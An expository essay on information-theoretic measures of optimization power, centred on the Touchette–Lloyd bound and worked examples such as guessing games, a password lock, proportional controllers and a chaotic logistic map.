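# Control information and entropy reduction as measures of optimization power

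## Entropy, mutual information and what a controller can achieve

Optimization power is how strongly a system steers its surroundings towards some outcomes rather than others. A thermostat does this weakly, while a chess program does it more strongly, but only on a chessboard. People in control theory, physics and AI safety have tried to measure optimization power, and many of their proposals draw on information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948. These proposals often use the entropy (roughly, the uncertainty) that a system removes from its surroundings and the information about those surroundings that it uses to do so.

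The hope for a numerical scale of optimization comes from Shannon's success in measuring information. According to *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), "information" was a vague and informal idea before his work. Afterwards it had a unit, the bit, that works the same way in every context.

Shannon's scale for information is universal because it ignores how much events matter, which is a reason to doubt it as a measure of optimization. Scarlett (2025) explains in *CS5275 Lecture 8* that the amount of information in an event depends only on its probability, "without any regard to significance or importance". News of a lottery win carries as many bits as news of an equally unlikely run of coin tosses. But optimization, in the everyday sense, depends on significance, because the system is meant to produce some outcomes rather than others. A measure in bits must therefore either do without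 goals or take them from somewhere else.

### The three quantities

Learning that an event of probability p has happened gives log₂(1/p) bits of information, so an event with probability 1/8 gives three bits. Everything in this section builds on this rule. Scarlett requires that information is never negative, that an event that is certain to happen gives none, that rarer events give more, that small changes in probability make small changes in information, and that the amounts for independent events add up. Only a logarithm meets all these conditions, and changing its base only changes the unit.

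Entropy is the average of that quantity over the possible states of X:

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits. The entropy of a system with N possible states is highest, at log₂ N bits, when all the states are equally likely, and is zero when the state is certain.

Mutual information is the drop in uncertainty about one variable that comes from learning another. Write H(X|C) for the entropy of X that remains, on average, after one learns C. Then

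I(X;C) = H(X) − H(X|C)

Suppose C is the reading of a sensor pointed at a fair coin, and the sensor errs one time in ten. The reading leaves 0.47 bits of the coin's original 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Observations therefore never increase uncertainty on average, but a particular observation can. In an example of Scarlett's, X has a 1% chance of being 1 and is otherwise 0, and one particular observation raises that chance to 50%. This increases the uncertainty about X from 0.08 bits to 1 bit.

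The last of the three, KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same states:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/Q(x))

If P is the coin that favours heads nine to one and Q is a fair coin, the KL divergence of P from Q is 0.53 bits. Swapping them gives 0.74 bits, so KL divergence isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Mutual information and entropy can both be written in terms of it. Mutual information is the KL divergence of the actual joint distribution of X and C from the one they would have if they were independent. With N states, entropy is below its maximum by exactly the KL divergence from the uniform distribution. Lowering entropy therefore means moving the distribution further from uniform, whichever states become more likely.

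### Blind and sighted controllers

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, applied these quantities to devices that act on other systems, and they worked the theory out at length in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004). Their model has three variables. X is the state of the system before control, C is the controller's action, and X' is the state afterwards. Three sets of probabilities connect them:

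- p(x), the starting distribution;
- p(c|x), the controller's policy, meaning how its action depends on the state;
- p(x'|x,c), the dynamics, meaning what becomes of a system in state x under action c.

The dynamics are a fixed fact about the system. Only the policy is up to whoever designs the controller.

A blind controller, such as a throttle or a hand brake (Touchette and Lloyd's examples), acts independently of the state, so I(X;C) = 0. A sighted controller's action depends on the state, so I(X;C) > 0. Engineers call these controllers "open-loop" and "closed-loop"; "blind" and "sighted" come from *Proof Explained*, a walk-through of Touchette and Lloyd's main theorem.

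The designer of a blind controller may still know the starting distribution and pick the best action for it. Randomizing the choice of action doesn't help. A controller that tosses a coin between two actions produces a mixture of their outcome distributions, and a mixture never has lower entropy than the lower-entropy of its two components. There is therefore a best blind controller that takes the same action every time.

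How that action affects entropy depends on the dynamics. If it maps states one to one, entropy stays the same. An action that maps several states to the same state can lower entropy, and one with a random result can raise it.

In this model, H(X') is the uncertainty about the final state for someone who has not seen what the controller did. Suppose a bit starts at 0 and the controller flips it or not depending on a fair coin toss. Anyone who sees the toss knows the final bit exactly, so H(X'|C) is zero, but H(X') is one bit, up from an initial entropy of zero. Touchette and Lloyd insist on H(X') because an observation can lower the observer's uncertainty without changing the system, as when someone reads a thermometer in a room.

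### The Touchette–Lloyd bound

The theorem limits how much entropy any controller can remove:

H(X) − H(X') ≤ blind maximum + I(X;C)

The blind maximum is the largest entropy reduction a blind controller could achieve from any starting distribution under the same dynamics. So each bit of information that the controller takes in allows at most one bit of entropy reduction beyond that maximum.

The proof is short. Take a sighted controller, fix one action c, and look only at the occasions when the controller takes it. On those occasions the state follows the distribution p(x|c), usually narrower than p(x), because the controller picked c in response to what it sensed. And on those occasions the controller does the same thing every time, which is just what a blind controller does. Within this slice of cases it *is* a blind controller, with a different starting distribution, so it can't beat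 the blind maximum:

H(X|C=c) − H(X'|C=c) ≤ blind maximum

This holds for every action, so it also holds for the average over actions:

H(X|C) − H(X'|C) ≤ blind maximum

Learning C can't raise uncertainty about X' on average, so H(X') is at least H(X'|C), and putting H(X') in its place keeps the inequality true. Now add I(X;C), which is H(X) − H(X|C), to both sides. The H(X|C) terms cancel and the bound is there. (Touchette and Lloyd's first proof, in 2000, took a more physical route. It enlarged the system and controller into a closed whole with constant entropy, then kept track of the correlations.)

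Keeping the terms that the proof throws away gives an exact account:

H(X) − H(X') = I(X;C) + [H(X|C) − H(X'|C)] − I(X';C)

A controller can thus fall short of the bound in two ways. Its individual actions may remove less entropy than the maximum for a blind controller. Or the final state may still contain information about which action the controller took, in which case I(X';C) is the number of bits the controller gathered but did not use to lower the entropy.

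*Proof Explained* uses a game to show why the blind maximum must range over all starting distributions, not just the one at hand. The state is a string of five binary digits, and the controller names a string. If it names the current one, the state becomes 00000. Otherwise, the state becomes a random string other than 00000. Suppose the starting state is equally likely to be either of two strings, so that H(X) is 1 bit. A fully sighted controller names the right string and ends with zero entropy, so it removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information. The best blind controller names one of the two strings, is right half the time, and ends with 3.48 bits of entropy, so its reduction is −2.48 bits.

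Using that figure in the bound would limit the sighted controller's entropy reduction to −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but the controller removed 1 bit. The figure is wrong because the proof applies the blind limit after the observation, when the sighted controller faces a single known string, and from that start a blind controller can avoid adding any entropy. The bound therefore uses the blind maximum over all starts, which is zero, and the resulting limit of 0 + 1 = 1 bit is exactly what the sighted controller removed.

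### A controller that can only keep or flip a bit

In Touchette and Lloyd's test case, the system is one bit, and the controller can either leave it alone or flip it.

The maximum entropy reduction for a blind controller is zero. Keeping the bit leaves its distribution unchanged. Flipping it swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1, which leaves the entropy unchanged because entropy depends only on the probabilities and not on their labels. Choosing at random between keeping and flipping raises the entropy unless the bit was already 50/50. For example, if the bit starts at 0 nine times in ten and the controller flips it on a coin toss, the bit ends at 50/50 and its entropy rises from 0.47 to 1.

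With a sensor that reads the bit correctly, the controller flips the bit when the reading is 1 and keeps it when the reading is 0, so the bit always ends at 0. If the bit is initially equally likely to be 0 or 1, its entropy falls from one bit to zero. The action is a copy of the initial bit, so I(X;C) is also one bit. The bound is therefore 1 ≤ 0 + 1, and the controller achieves equality.

With a faulty sensor, the entropy reduction depends on the bit's initial distribution. The final bit is 1 exactly when the sensor has erred, so if the sensor errs one time in ten, the bit always ends with a 90/10 distribution. From a fair start, entropy falls by 0.53 bits, which equals the information the sensor supplies. If the bit instead starts at 90/10 in favour of 0, the controller changes a 1 to a 0 in 9% of runs and a 0 to a 1 in another 9%, so the distribution stays the same. The action still carries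 0.21 bits about the initial state, but the controller removes no entropy. In the exact account, the term I(X';C) accounts for all 0.21 bits.

| Starting chances of 0 and 1 | Controller | Entropy removed (bits) | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | blind, always keeps | 0 | 0 |
| 90/10 | blind, flips on a coin toss | −0.53 | 0 |
| 50/50 | sighted, perfect sensor | 1 | 1 |
| 90/10 | sighted, perfect sensor | 0.47 | 0.47 |
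| 50/50 | sighted, sensor errs 10% of the time | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90/10 | sighted, sensor errs 10% of the time | 0 | 0.21 |

Touchette and Lloyd define efficiency as the entropy advantage over blind control divided by the information used. Measured against the best blind controller, both perfect sensors score 1. The faulty sensor scores 1 from the fair start and 0 from the lopsided one, even though its error rate is the same in both cases. This suggests that these numbers depend on both the controller and its circumstances.

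### Holding a system steady

Most controllers act repeatedly on a system whose state keeps being disturbed, and here the blind maximum can be negative. Touchette and Lloyd simulated the logistic map, a standard example from chaos theory in which each new state is r·x·(1 − x). For suitable values of r, nearby starting points drift apart at every step, so any blind action leaves more uncertainty than before. At r = 3.7825, a small interval of possible states stretches by a factor of about 1.5 per step, which adds 0.59 bits of entropy. A controller must therefore take in at least 0.59 bits per step just to keep the entropy constant, and it can't confine the state to an interval narrower than about 1.5 times the resolution of its sensor. In simulations with around 10,000 trajectories, a controller whose sensor rounds its readings came close to this limit, but one with Gaussian noise in its sensor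 stayed well short of the corresponding limit.

Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control*, prove a related bound in continuous time for systems that a controller holds in a steady state. Information must flow from the system to the control actions at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the control were switched off. They apply this bound to a single bit that flips spontaneously at a constant rate. If the bit flips on average once per second from either state, a controller needs at least 0.49 bits of information per second to keep it at 0 for 70% of the time.

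The controller that does this job with the least information corrects the bit when it is wrong but, surprisingly, also flips it from 0 to 1 about 0.43 times per second while it is at 0. These errors make its actions less informative about the state, so it needs less information for the same performance. Leighton and colleagues leave to future work the task of moving a system from one state to another in a finite time, which is closer to what people usually mean by optimizing. The one-step bound does cover a change of that kind.

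### Three candidates and what to ask of them

The bound relates three numbers, and each could be a measure of optimization power:

- **Entropy reduction**, H(X) − H(X'), is what the system achieves.
- **Information used**, I(X;C), is what the controller draws on.
- **Excess reduction** is the entropy reduction minus the blind maximum. When it is positive, the controller must have used at least that many bits.

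The three measures are equal for the single bit with a perfect sensor, but they differ in other cases. The controller of the logistic map holds the entropy constant, so it removes none from one step to the next. Its excess reduction is still about 0.59 bits per step, and it uses at least that much information. With the faulty sensor in the last row of the table, the information is positive, but the entropy reduction and the excess reduction are both zero.

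Some competing definitions come from outside control theory. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks outcomes by preference and measures, in bits, how unlikely an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would be without an optimizer. Other definitions are based on whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance.

A good measure of optimization power should count the system's contribution and not that of its surroundings, and it should rise when the system steers better. If the dynamics send every state to the same place whatever the controller does, entropy falls, but the controller did not cause this. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gave the example of getting a taco, which is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a score for getting tacos may mostly measure where one lives.

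Two observers should also compute the same number. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because every quantity above depends on a probability distribution that somebody has to supply. In the same comment thread, one reader complained that if the score depends on prior beliefs, then learning how an agent works makes its results look less optimized. Another replied that the relevant beliefs are those of someone who assumes there is no optimizer around. The keep-or-flip bit has the same problem. If an observer gives even odds on the initial bit, the controller with the perfect sensor removes one bit of entropy. For an observer who already knew that the bit was 1, H(X) is zero, so the same flip removes no entropy.

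Touchette and Lloyd treated entropy reduction as only part of control. In their 2000 paper, they wrote that controlling a system "requires more than limiting its entropy", though they called the ability to limit it a prerequisite. In 2004 they added that other applications may call for other quantities, such as the KL divergence between the final distribution and a target one, and that someone who wants to mix a system thoroughly will try to raise its entropy. If the sensor in their one-bit example is always wrong, the controller flips every 0 and keeps every 1, so the bit always ends at 1. When the bit is equally likely to start at 0 or 1, this controller removes one bit of entropy and uses one bit of information, just as the controller with the perfect sensor did, but if the goal was to get a 0, it fails on every run.

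## Information used by the controller as the measure

A controller usually needs information about a system's state to steer it, so the amount it uses is a possible measure of its optimization power. By the Touchette–Lloyd bound, a controller that reduces entropy by three bits more than the blind maximum must have used at least three bits of information, but a controller can also take in three bits and do nothing useful with them. Similarly, a controller that takes in the information required by Leighton and colleagues' bound for steady control may still fail.

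A barometer is an extreme case. Its needle position carries several bits about the air pressure, but moving the needle does not change the pressure. If the needle position counts as C, I(X;C) is large, yet nobody would call the barometer an optimizer of air pressure. One could exclude such cases by requiring that the action affect the state, but some controllers meet that requirement and still waste all their information about it.

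### The five-bit guessing game

*Proof Explained* describes another guessing game. As in the previous section's game, a correct guess turns the five-digit string into 00000, but a wrong guess now leaves it unchanged. All 32 strings are equally likely at the start, so H(X) is 5 bits.

The best blind player names the same string every time, such as 11111. Two of the 32 starting strings end up as 00000 and the other 30 don't change, which leaves 4.94 bits of entropy. A player who sees the whole string names it and leaves no entropy.

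Another player also sees the whole string but names its bitwise opposite, with every 0 and 1 swapped. Anyone who hears the guess can work out the string, so I(X;C) is five bits, the highest possible value. But every guess is wrong, so the player removes no entropy and does slightly worse than someone guessing 11111 blindly. As a measure of optimization power, I(X;C) gives this player the same score as one who always names the correct string.

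Players who see only the first few digits can fill in the rest with 1s as a guess. Each digit they see is one bit of information.

| Information used (bits) | Entropy left (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Added by the last digit seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | – |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.28 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.83 |

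The first digit adds less than a tenth of a bit of entropy reduction and the fifth adds almost three bits, because a guess with even one wrong digit achieves nothing.

Entropy reduction also depends on which facts the player learns. Suppose a sensor reports the exact string unless it is one of ten particular strings, including 00000, when it reports only "one of the ten". The player names the exact string when it is known and otherwise always names the same one of the other nine strings on that list. This player uses 3.96 bits, slightly less than the player who sees four digits, but leaves only 1.56 bits of entropy instead of 2.83. So a player can use more information than another and still reduce entropy less, even when both use what they see as well as possible.

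### Inferring the information from the outcome

The bound is most useful to an observer who can't see the player's actions and knows only the rules of the game and the entropy before and after. How much could this observer infer about the player who sees four digits?

The observer first needs the blind maximum. A blind player who names 11111 can only merge that string with 00000, which leaves every other string unchanged. The merger removes the most entropy when the starting string is equally likely to be either of the two, so the blind maximum is 1 bit. The four-digit player removed 2.17 bits, so the observer can infer that this player used at least 1.17 bits of information, though the player actually used 4.

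The exact account from the previous section explains the difference. The player's individual actions, each taken on the two strings that fit what the player saw, removed only 0.06 bits on average. In the final state, 1.89 bits remained visible, because after a wrong guess the string remains and its first four digits reveal what the player guessed. The sum is 4 + 0.06 − 1.89 = 2.17 bits. An observer who could also see the guesses could use H(X'|C) in place of H(X') and infer 3.06 bits. But as *Proof Explained* points out, someone who already knows the actions can probably calculate the mutual information directly.

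Changing the initial distribution works better. If the string always ends in 1, the initial entropy is 4 bits, and the four-digit player guesses right every time and removes all of it. The observer can now infer at least 3 bits. In the harsher game of the previous section, where a wrong guess scrambles the string, the blind maximum is zero, so the observer can infer all 4 bits that the same player removes from the same start. If all 32 strings were equally likely, the observer could infer only 1.52 bits in the harsher game.

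The player's excess reduction is 1.17, 3, 1.52 or 4 bits, depending on the start and the rules, even though the player does exactly the same thing in all four cases. I(X;C) is 4 bits every time. This consistency is an advantage when describing the player, but it also means that an observer can't use I(X;C) to judge whether the player is doing any good.

### A controller that trusts its sensor too much

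Ordinary controllers waste information too, not only perverse ones like the player who names the opposite string. Touchette and Lloyd study the proportional controller, a common type that pushes a system back towards a target by an amount proportional to the measured error. Let the target be 0 and let the state X follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance P. The sensor adds independent Gaussian noise of variance N. The controller subtracts the reading from the state, which cancels the true value and leaves only the sensor's error, so the new state X' has variance N, whatever P was.

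The entropy that the controller removes is

H(X) − H(X') = ½ log₂(P/N)

and the information it uses is

I(X;C) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

The blind maximum is zero, because a blind action only shifts the whole distribution. The information always exceeds the reduction, but only slightly when the sensor is good. If P is 15 times N, the controller uses 2 bits of information and removes 1.95 bits of entropy. If P equals N, it uses half a bit and removes nothing, because it replaces the original spread with an equal spread of sensor error. If N is four times P, it uses 0.16 bits and adds a full bit of entropy, so doing nothing would be better.

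The remedy is to trust the reading less. If the controller subtracts only a fraction of the reading, with that fraction (the gain) set to

γ = P/(P + N)

then X' has variance PN/(P + N), and the entropy reduction rises to ½ log₂(1 + P/N), exactly the information used. At P = N the right gain is one half. The variance halves and the controller removes half a bit.

I(X;C) is the same at every nonzero gain, because multiplying a reading by a known nonzero constant doesn't change the information in it. At P = N the controller uses half a bit at any such gain, but it removes half a bit of entropy at a gain of one half, removes none at a gain of 1, and adds 1.16 bits at a gain of 2. An engineer therefore couldn't use I(X;C) to choose among nonzero gains.

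Touchette and Lloyd attribute the loss to overlap between the states that trigger different actions. With Gaussian noise, the same state can trigger many different actions, and the controller's randomness carries over into the final state. A sensor that rounds its readings to a grid avoids this problem because each state triggers a single action, and the controller moves every cell of the grid onto the same small interval around the target. If X is initially uniform over a whole number of cells, this controller removes exactly one bit of entropy for each bit of information it uses, without tuning. This is why the rounding sensor came close to the limit in the logistic-map simulations and the Gaussian one didn't.

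Physicists meet the same problem in information engines, devices that use measurements to extract work from heat. Ruiz-Pino and Prados (2025), in *Entropic balance with feedback control*, model a particle that jiggles in a landscape of hills and valleys. A controller measures the particle's position at regular intervals. When the particle is on high ground, the controller turns the landscape upside down, the particle's energy drops, and the controller collects the difference as work. They prove that, with perfect measurements and no outside force, the work (in units set by the temperature) equals the information from the measurements minus a term called the "unavailable information". As the measurements become less accurate, the work shrinks, and it reaches zero while they still carry some information about the particle's position. Beyond that point, the controller's choices still depend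 on where the particle is, but the engine uses more work than it yields.

### The efficiency ratio

One could try to repair the measure by measuring how well a controller uses its information. Touchette and Lloyd's efficiency ratio does this by dividing the entropy advantage over blind control by I(X;C). They call a controller optimal if the ratio is 1 and sub-optimal if it is less. At P = N, the Gaussian controller scores 0 with a gain of 1 and 1 with the right gain. In the gentle guessing game, with the best blind player as the baseline, the player who sees everything scores 0.99, the four-digit player 0.53 and the player who names the opposite −0.01. This ordering is more sensible than the one I(X;C) gives.

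However, the ratio measures efficiency rather than optimization power, because it ignores scale. A controller that uses one bit perfectly scores 1, and so does one that uses a million bits perfectly.

The ratio can also exceed 1, which Touchette and Lloyd's two categories don't allow for. In the harsher guessing game, with two equally likely starting strings, the sighted player's efficiency is 3.48, because one bit of information gave an advantage of 3.48 bits over the best blind player. The fifth digit in the gentle game had a similar effect.

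### A ten-bit password and a thousand-bit string

This seems to contradict the theorem. Touchette and Lloyd call feedback control "essentially a zero sum game" in the abstract of their first paper. People often shorten the bound to the slogan that one bit of information allows at most one bit of optimization.

A lock can make the conflict arbitrarily large. Suppose a random 10-bit password protects a string of 1,000 random bits. The controller gets one try at the password. If it enters the right one, the whole string resets to zeros, and otherwise nothing changes. The state consists of the password and the string, so its initial entropy is 1,010 bits.

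A controller that can read the password uses ten bits of information and resets the string every time. Only the password remains uncertain, so H(X') is 10 bits and the controller has removed 1,000 bits. A blind controller facing the same uncertainty guesses the password correctly once in 1,024 tries and removes 0.98 bits. The ten bits of information therefore give an advantage of 999 bits, an efficiency ratio of about 100. The ratio grows without limit as the string gets longer.

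The theorem still holds because its blind maximum is taken over all starting distributions, including those that put all the probability on a single password and leave the string random. From such a start, a blind controller that always enters that password removes 1,000 bits. The blind maximum is therefore 1,000 bits, so the theorem allows a reduction of up to 1,000 + 10 = 1,010 bits, and the controller that reads the password is within this bound.

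As in the harsher guessing game, the inequality would be false if the baseline covered only blind controllers that face the same uncertainty. The limit would then be 0.98 + 10 = 10.98 bits, but the controller removed 1,000. Touchette and Lloyd's first paper defines the blind term as the maximum reduction that open-loop control can achieve and doesn't mention the starting distribution. Their 2004 paper states that the maximum is taken over every input distribution.

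The blind controller senses nothing during the run, but it may have known the password before it started. If every action only rearranges the states, as with the bit that a controller can keep or flip, a blind controller cannot reduce entropy from any starting distribution, and the slogan is true as people usually understand it. The same holds for the Gaussian controller. The usual understanding fails when an action's power to remove entropy depends on the state in which the controller takes it.

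Because the baseline is wide, the controller that reads the password has an excess reduction of zero, so an observer who relies on the bound can't infer that it knew anything. Intuitively, its success suggests that it did, since a guess would have worked one time in 1,024 (ten bits by Yudkowsky's ranking of outcomes). The measured value of the password also depends on allowing only one try. A controller that could enter all 1,024 passwords in turn could reset the string with no information about the state.

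### How much one bit can unlock

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, asked how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock, and conjectured that the answer was one. In his setup, a system receives a randomly chosen goal and an observation, and then acts. He measured optimization by how many bits somebody could learn about the goal from the outcome, not by entropy reduction. A system that brings about whichever of a thousand outcomes it is told to scores about ten bits, and one that always produces the same outcome scores zero.

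This turns the question into one about communication, where the goal is the message, the action is the signal sent, and the outcome is the signal received. The observation gives the sender, but not the receiver, some information about the noise in the channel.

Wentworth soon found a counterexample, building on attempts by people who had replied to the question. A channel can carry a million bits, but only if the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who doesn't know the password gets about a billionth of a bit through on average, compared with a million bits for one who does. So the conjecture is false, for much the same reason that the slogan fails for the lock.

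Information theorists had already shown that one bit of knowledge about a channel's state can add more than one bit to its capacity. Jafar's *Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information* considers a channel that accepts the numbers from 0 to 2N − 1. At each use, the channel is equally likely to be in a state that transmits even numbers and erases odd ones, or in a state that does the reverse. If N is 1,024, knowing the current state raises the amount a sender can get through from 5.5 to 10 bits per use. This gain of 4.5 bits grows with the logarithm of N, so it has no upper limit.

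Jafar also proved that the same knowledge helps far less at the receiver, where one extra bit per use raises the capacity by at most one bit. The slogan seems to express this rule, which does hold for observers, because their extra bit only adds to whatever else they have learned. A controller is in the position of the sender, who can use an extra bit to change the signal itself.

When the controller gets the information also matters. If the sender in Jafar's example learns the channel's state only after each use, from a perfect report of what the receiver got, it knows every past state exactly. The capacity still doesn't rise, because the next state is a fresh coin toss.

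Although one bit of observation can yield any number of bits of optimization, Wentworth suggested that each bit can at most roughly double what the system could achieve without it. A system that can't see a k-bit observation can still guess it and act on the guess, which will be right at least some of the time, or once in 2ᵏ tries if all the values are equally likely. Seeing the observation should therefore multiply the system's bits of optimization by about 2ᵏ at most. This informal argument can't be quite right as it stands, because multiplying zero always gives zero. In the keep-or-flip example, a blind controller facing a 50/50 start achieves zero bits of optimization, and one bit of observation raises that to one.

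Some people in the discussion felt that the lock was a cheat, since in most of the world a short code doesn't produce an enormous effect. Others replied that small pieces of knowledge do have enormous effects, such as knowing which catalyst makes ammonia for fertilizer. But that is knowledge of how the world works, which belongs to the dynamics p(x'|x,c), while I(X;C) measures only knowledge of the state the world is in. Two chemists who have read the same instruments may have the same I(X;C) even if only one of them knows the right catalyst.

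At the microscopic level, the laws of physics map states one to one, so they can't simply erase a random string. A lock that obeyed such laws might swap the 1,000 random bits for 1,000 blank ones stored beforehand, leaving the string as zeros and the store random. Every action would only rearrange the joint states of the string, the store and the password, so the blind maximum is zero and ten bits of information can remove at most ten bits of entropy from the three together. The swap removes none, because it only moves the randomness from the string to the store.

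## Entropy that falls without a controller

Entropy reduction counts only what happens to the system, so a controller gets no credit for information that it wastes. But entropy can also fall when there is no controller at all, and this leads to an argument against the measure:

1. If entropy reduction measures optimization, then whatever lowers a system's entropy optimizes it, and whatever lowers it further optimizes it more strongly.
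2. Some dynamics send every state to the same final state. They lower entropy to zero, which is as low as it can go, and no controller is involved.
3. So either those dynamics optimize as strongly as anything can, or entropy reduction does not measure optimization.

One could object to the second premise by counting entropy everywhere. Touchette and Lloyd derive from the second law of thermodynamics that when a blind controller removes entropy from a system, the entropy of the controller and its surroundings must rise by at least as much. A pendulum that swings to rest warms the air, so total entropy doesn't fall. But builders who turn a heap of bricks into a house also warm the air, so total entropy doesn't fall in their case either. A measure that counts their work as optimization has to cover only part of the world, and in parts of the world entropy often falls by itself.

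### Strings, buttons and earplugs

*Proof Explained* gives the simplest case, in which the dynamics turn every five-digit binary string into 00000 whatever the controller does. If all 32 strings are equally likely at the start, entropy falls from five bits to zero. In the guessing game, the player who saw the whole string and named it also removed five bits, so entropy reduction can't be used to distinguish this player from no player at all.

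In another version, one action turns every string into 00000 and all other actions leave the string alone. If there are 32 actions, someone who always picks the right one removes five bits without looking at the string, while someone who picks at random removes 0.02 bits. I(X;C) is zero for both, but the first person knows which action resets the string. This is knowledge of the dynamics, like the chemist's knowledge of the right catalyst. *Proof Explained* attributes the whole reduction to the environment. That is fair if the question is whether the controller senses anything, but it seems harsh if the question is whether the controller steers, because a random action would nearly always have left the string as it was.

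Earplugs and noise-cancelling headphones show the same contrast. Earplugs muffle whatever sound arrives. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy through a speaker, so the two waves largely cancel. Let X be the sound pressure outside the ear at some instant, C the pressure the speaker adds, and X' the pressure that reaches the ear.

Suppose the earplugs let through a tenth of the sound pressure. At a fixed resolution, a range a tenth as wide contains a tenth as many distinguishable values, so entropy falls by log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. Suppose the headphones' padding lets through half the pressure, which removes one bit, and the speaker makes perfect use of two bits of information from the microphone to remove two more. The headphones remove three bits in total, so they rank below the earplugs on entropy reduction.

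Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) makes a similar comparison between a tortoise's shell and a fencer who wears no armour and parries every thrust. The shell blocks attacks passively, while the fencer needs information about what is coming. Ashby nevertheless called such defences "fundamentally the same", because both stop the variety of the attacks from reaching vital parts of the body. Entropy reduction doesn't distinguish between them either, which is reasonable for explaining survival but less so for measuring how strongly something optimizes.

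### Subtracting the blind maximum

The natural remedy is to subtract what a blind controller could have achieved, which leaves the excess reduction.

| Case | Entropy removed (bits) | Blind maximum (bits) | Excess reduction (bits) | Information used (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every string becomes 00000 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel, right button every time | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Panel, random button | 0.02 | 5 | −4.98 | 0 |
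| Earplugs | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Headphones | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The headphones now score higher than the earplugs, and the dynamics that need no controller score zero. But the blind maximum is taken over all starting distributions, including ones irrelevant to the case at hand, so subtracting it can remove too much credit. This is why the controller that read the ten-bit password received no credit.

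The problem is clearer with a machine that can develop a fault. Normally, a controller can flip any of the ten digits of a binary string, but if the machine has the fault, the string resets to zeros whatever the controller does. Suppose the machine is working normally. A controller that reads a random string and flips every 1 uses ten bits of information to remove ten bits of entropy, and no blind controller could remove any. But if the machine had the fault, a blind controller would remove ten bits from a random string, so the blind maximum is ten bits and the excess reduction is zero.

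The proof of the bound allows a partial repair, because it applies the blind limit only to the distributions that a sighted controller faces after an observation. No observation can make an impossible state possible, so starting distributions that include impossible states can be left out. If the fault is impossible, the blind maximum drops to zero and the controller gets credit for its ten bits. But if an observer assigns the fault a probability of one in a billion, the blind maximum returns to ten bits and the controller loses that credit. The repair also does not help with the password lock, where every password is possible.

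Another option is to subtract only what the best blind controller would achieve if it began from the actual start. The controller of the ten-digit string is then credited with its ten bits. But, as with the password lock, the difference can far exceed the information used, so an observer who finds it positive can infer that the controller sensed something, but not how much. If the blind maximum is too large, it can also make a bound on reaching a stated goal uninformative.

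### Where the controller ends

Calculating the excess reduction also requires distinguishing the controller from the system it controls. Suppose a room is equally likely to be at any of 16 temperatures, in whole degrees from 12 to 27 °C, and a thermostat with a heater and a cooler brings it to 20 °C. Each action changes the temperature by a fixed amount, so a blind controller can't remove any entropy. The thermostat uses four bits of information to remove four bits of entropy, so its excess reduction is four bits.

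If the thermostat is counted as part of the room, there is no controller, only a room that goes to 20 °C from wherever it starts, just as every string became 00000. The blind maximum is now four bits and the excess reduction is zero, though nothing physical has changed. Even the entropy reduction disappears if the thermostat keeps a log of its readings. The log is then part of the state and records the starting temperature, so the whole system has four bits of entropy before and after.

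Ashby noticed the same thing in a telephone exchange, where a selector tries one line after another until it finds a free one. If we ignore the interactions between the selector and the lines, the exchange is simply a system that runs by itself to an equilibrium. Ashby concluded that any system that settles into a suitable equilibrium shows "a simple form of regulation". He also warned that we can define many equally plausible "systems" on the same real object, and that an answer "may depend grossly on which system it happens to be applied to".

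Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, does not draw a boundary between the optimizer and the rest of the system. Flint compares asking which part of a system is the optimizer to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting. By contrast, *Optimizer*, a wiki page by the research group Dovetail, suggests a test. If two states of a system differ only in one region, and only one of the states leads to optimization, this is good evidence that the region is responsible. A thermostat passes this test because if someone replaces it with a broken one, the room no longer goes to 20 °C.

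But the cable that powers the thermostat passes this test too. Filan (2018), in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, raised a similar problem: he couldn't earn any money without his liver, yet it seems wrong to say that his liver is optimizing his bank balance. The test can also miss a controller when changing one part has no effect but changing several does. If a room has two thermostats and either can control the temperature alone, changing just one may make no difference.

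### Holding a chaotic system in place

Conversely, entropy reduction gives no credit to a controller that keeps things as they are. Ashby pointed out that a successful fencer gathers a great deal of information during a duel, but his blood volume stays normal, "much as if the duel had not occurred". The entropy of his blood volume is the same before and after, so the measured reduction is zero. According to Touchette and Lloyd, stabilizing a system requires the ability to lower its entropy or to shield it from sources of entropy. H(X) − H(X') doesn't measure the shielding.

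Touchette and Lloyd's simulations of the logistic map show both kinds of work. With its parameter r at 3.7825, the map has a fixed point at about 0.7356. A state exactly at this point stays there, but a state slightly to one side jumps to the other side and lands about 1.78 times as far away. The controller adjusts r whenever its sensor places the state in a small region around the fixed point, which was 0.725 to 0.745 in one run. The adjustment is proportional to the measured distance from the fixed point. With the gain used in that run, a small error shrinks at each step to about 0.42 times its previous size.

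Without control, the entropy of a group of nearby trajectories rose steadily until the states had spread over nearly the whole range from 0 to 1, then levelled off. When the controller came on, entropy fell rapidly as the trajectories gathered around the fixed point, then stayed almost constant. In the run they plotted, Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller off after 100 steps, and the instability returned at once. Only the short period in which the controller gathers the trajectories counts toward entropy reduction, even though the controller is still needed to hold them there for the long period that follows.

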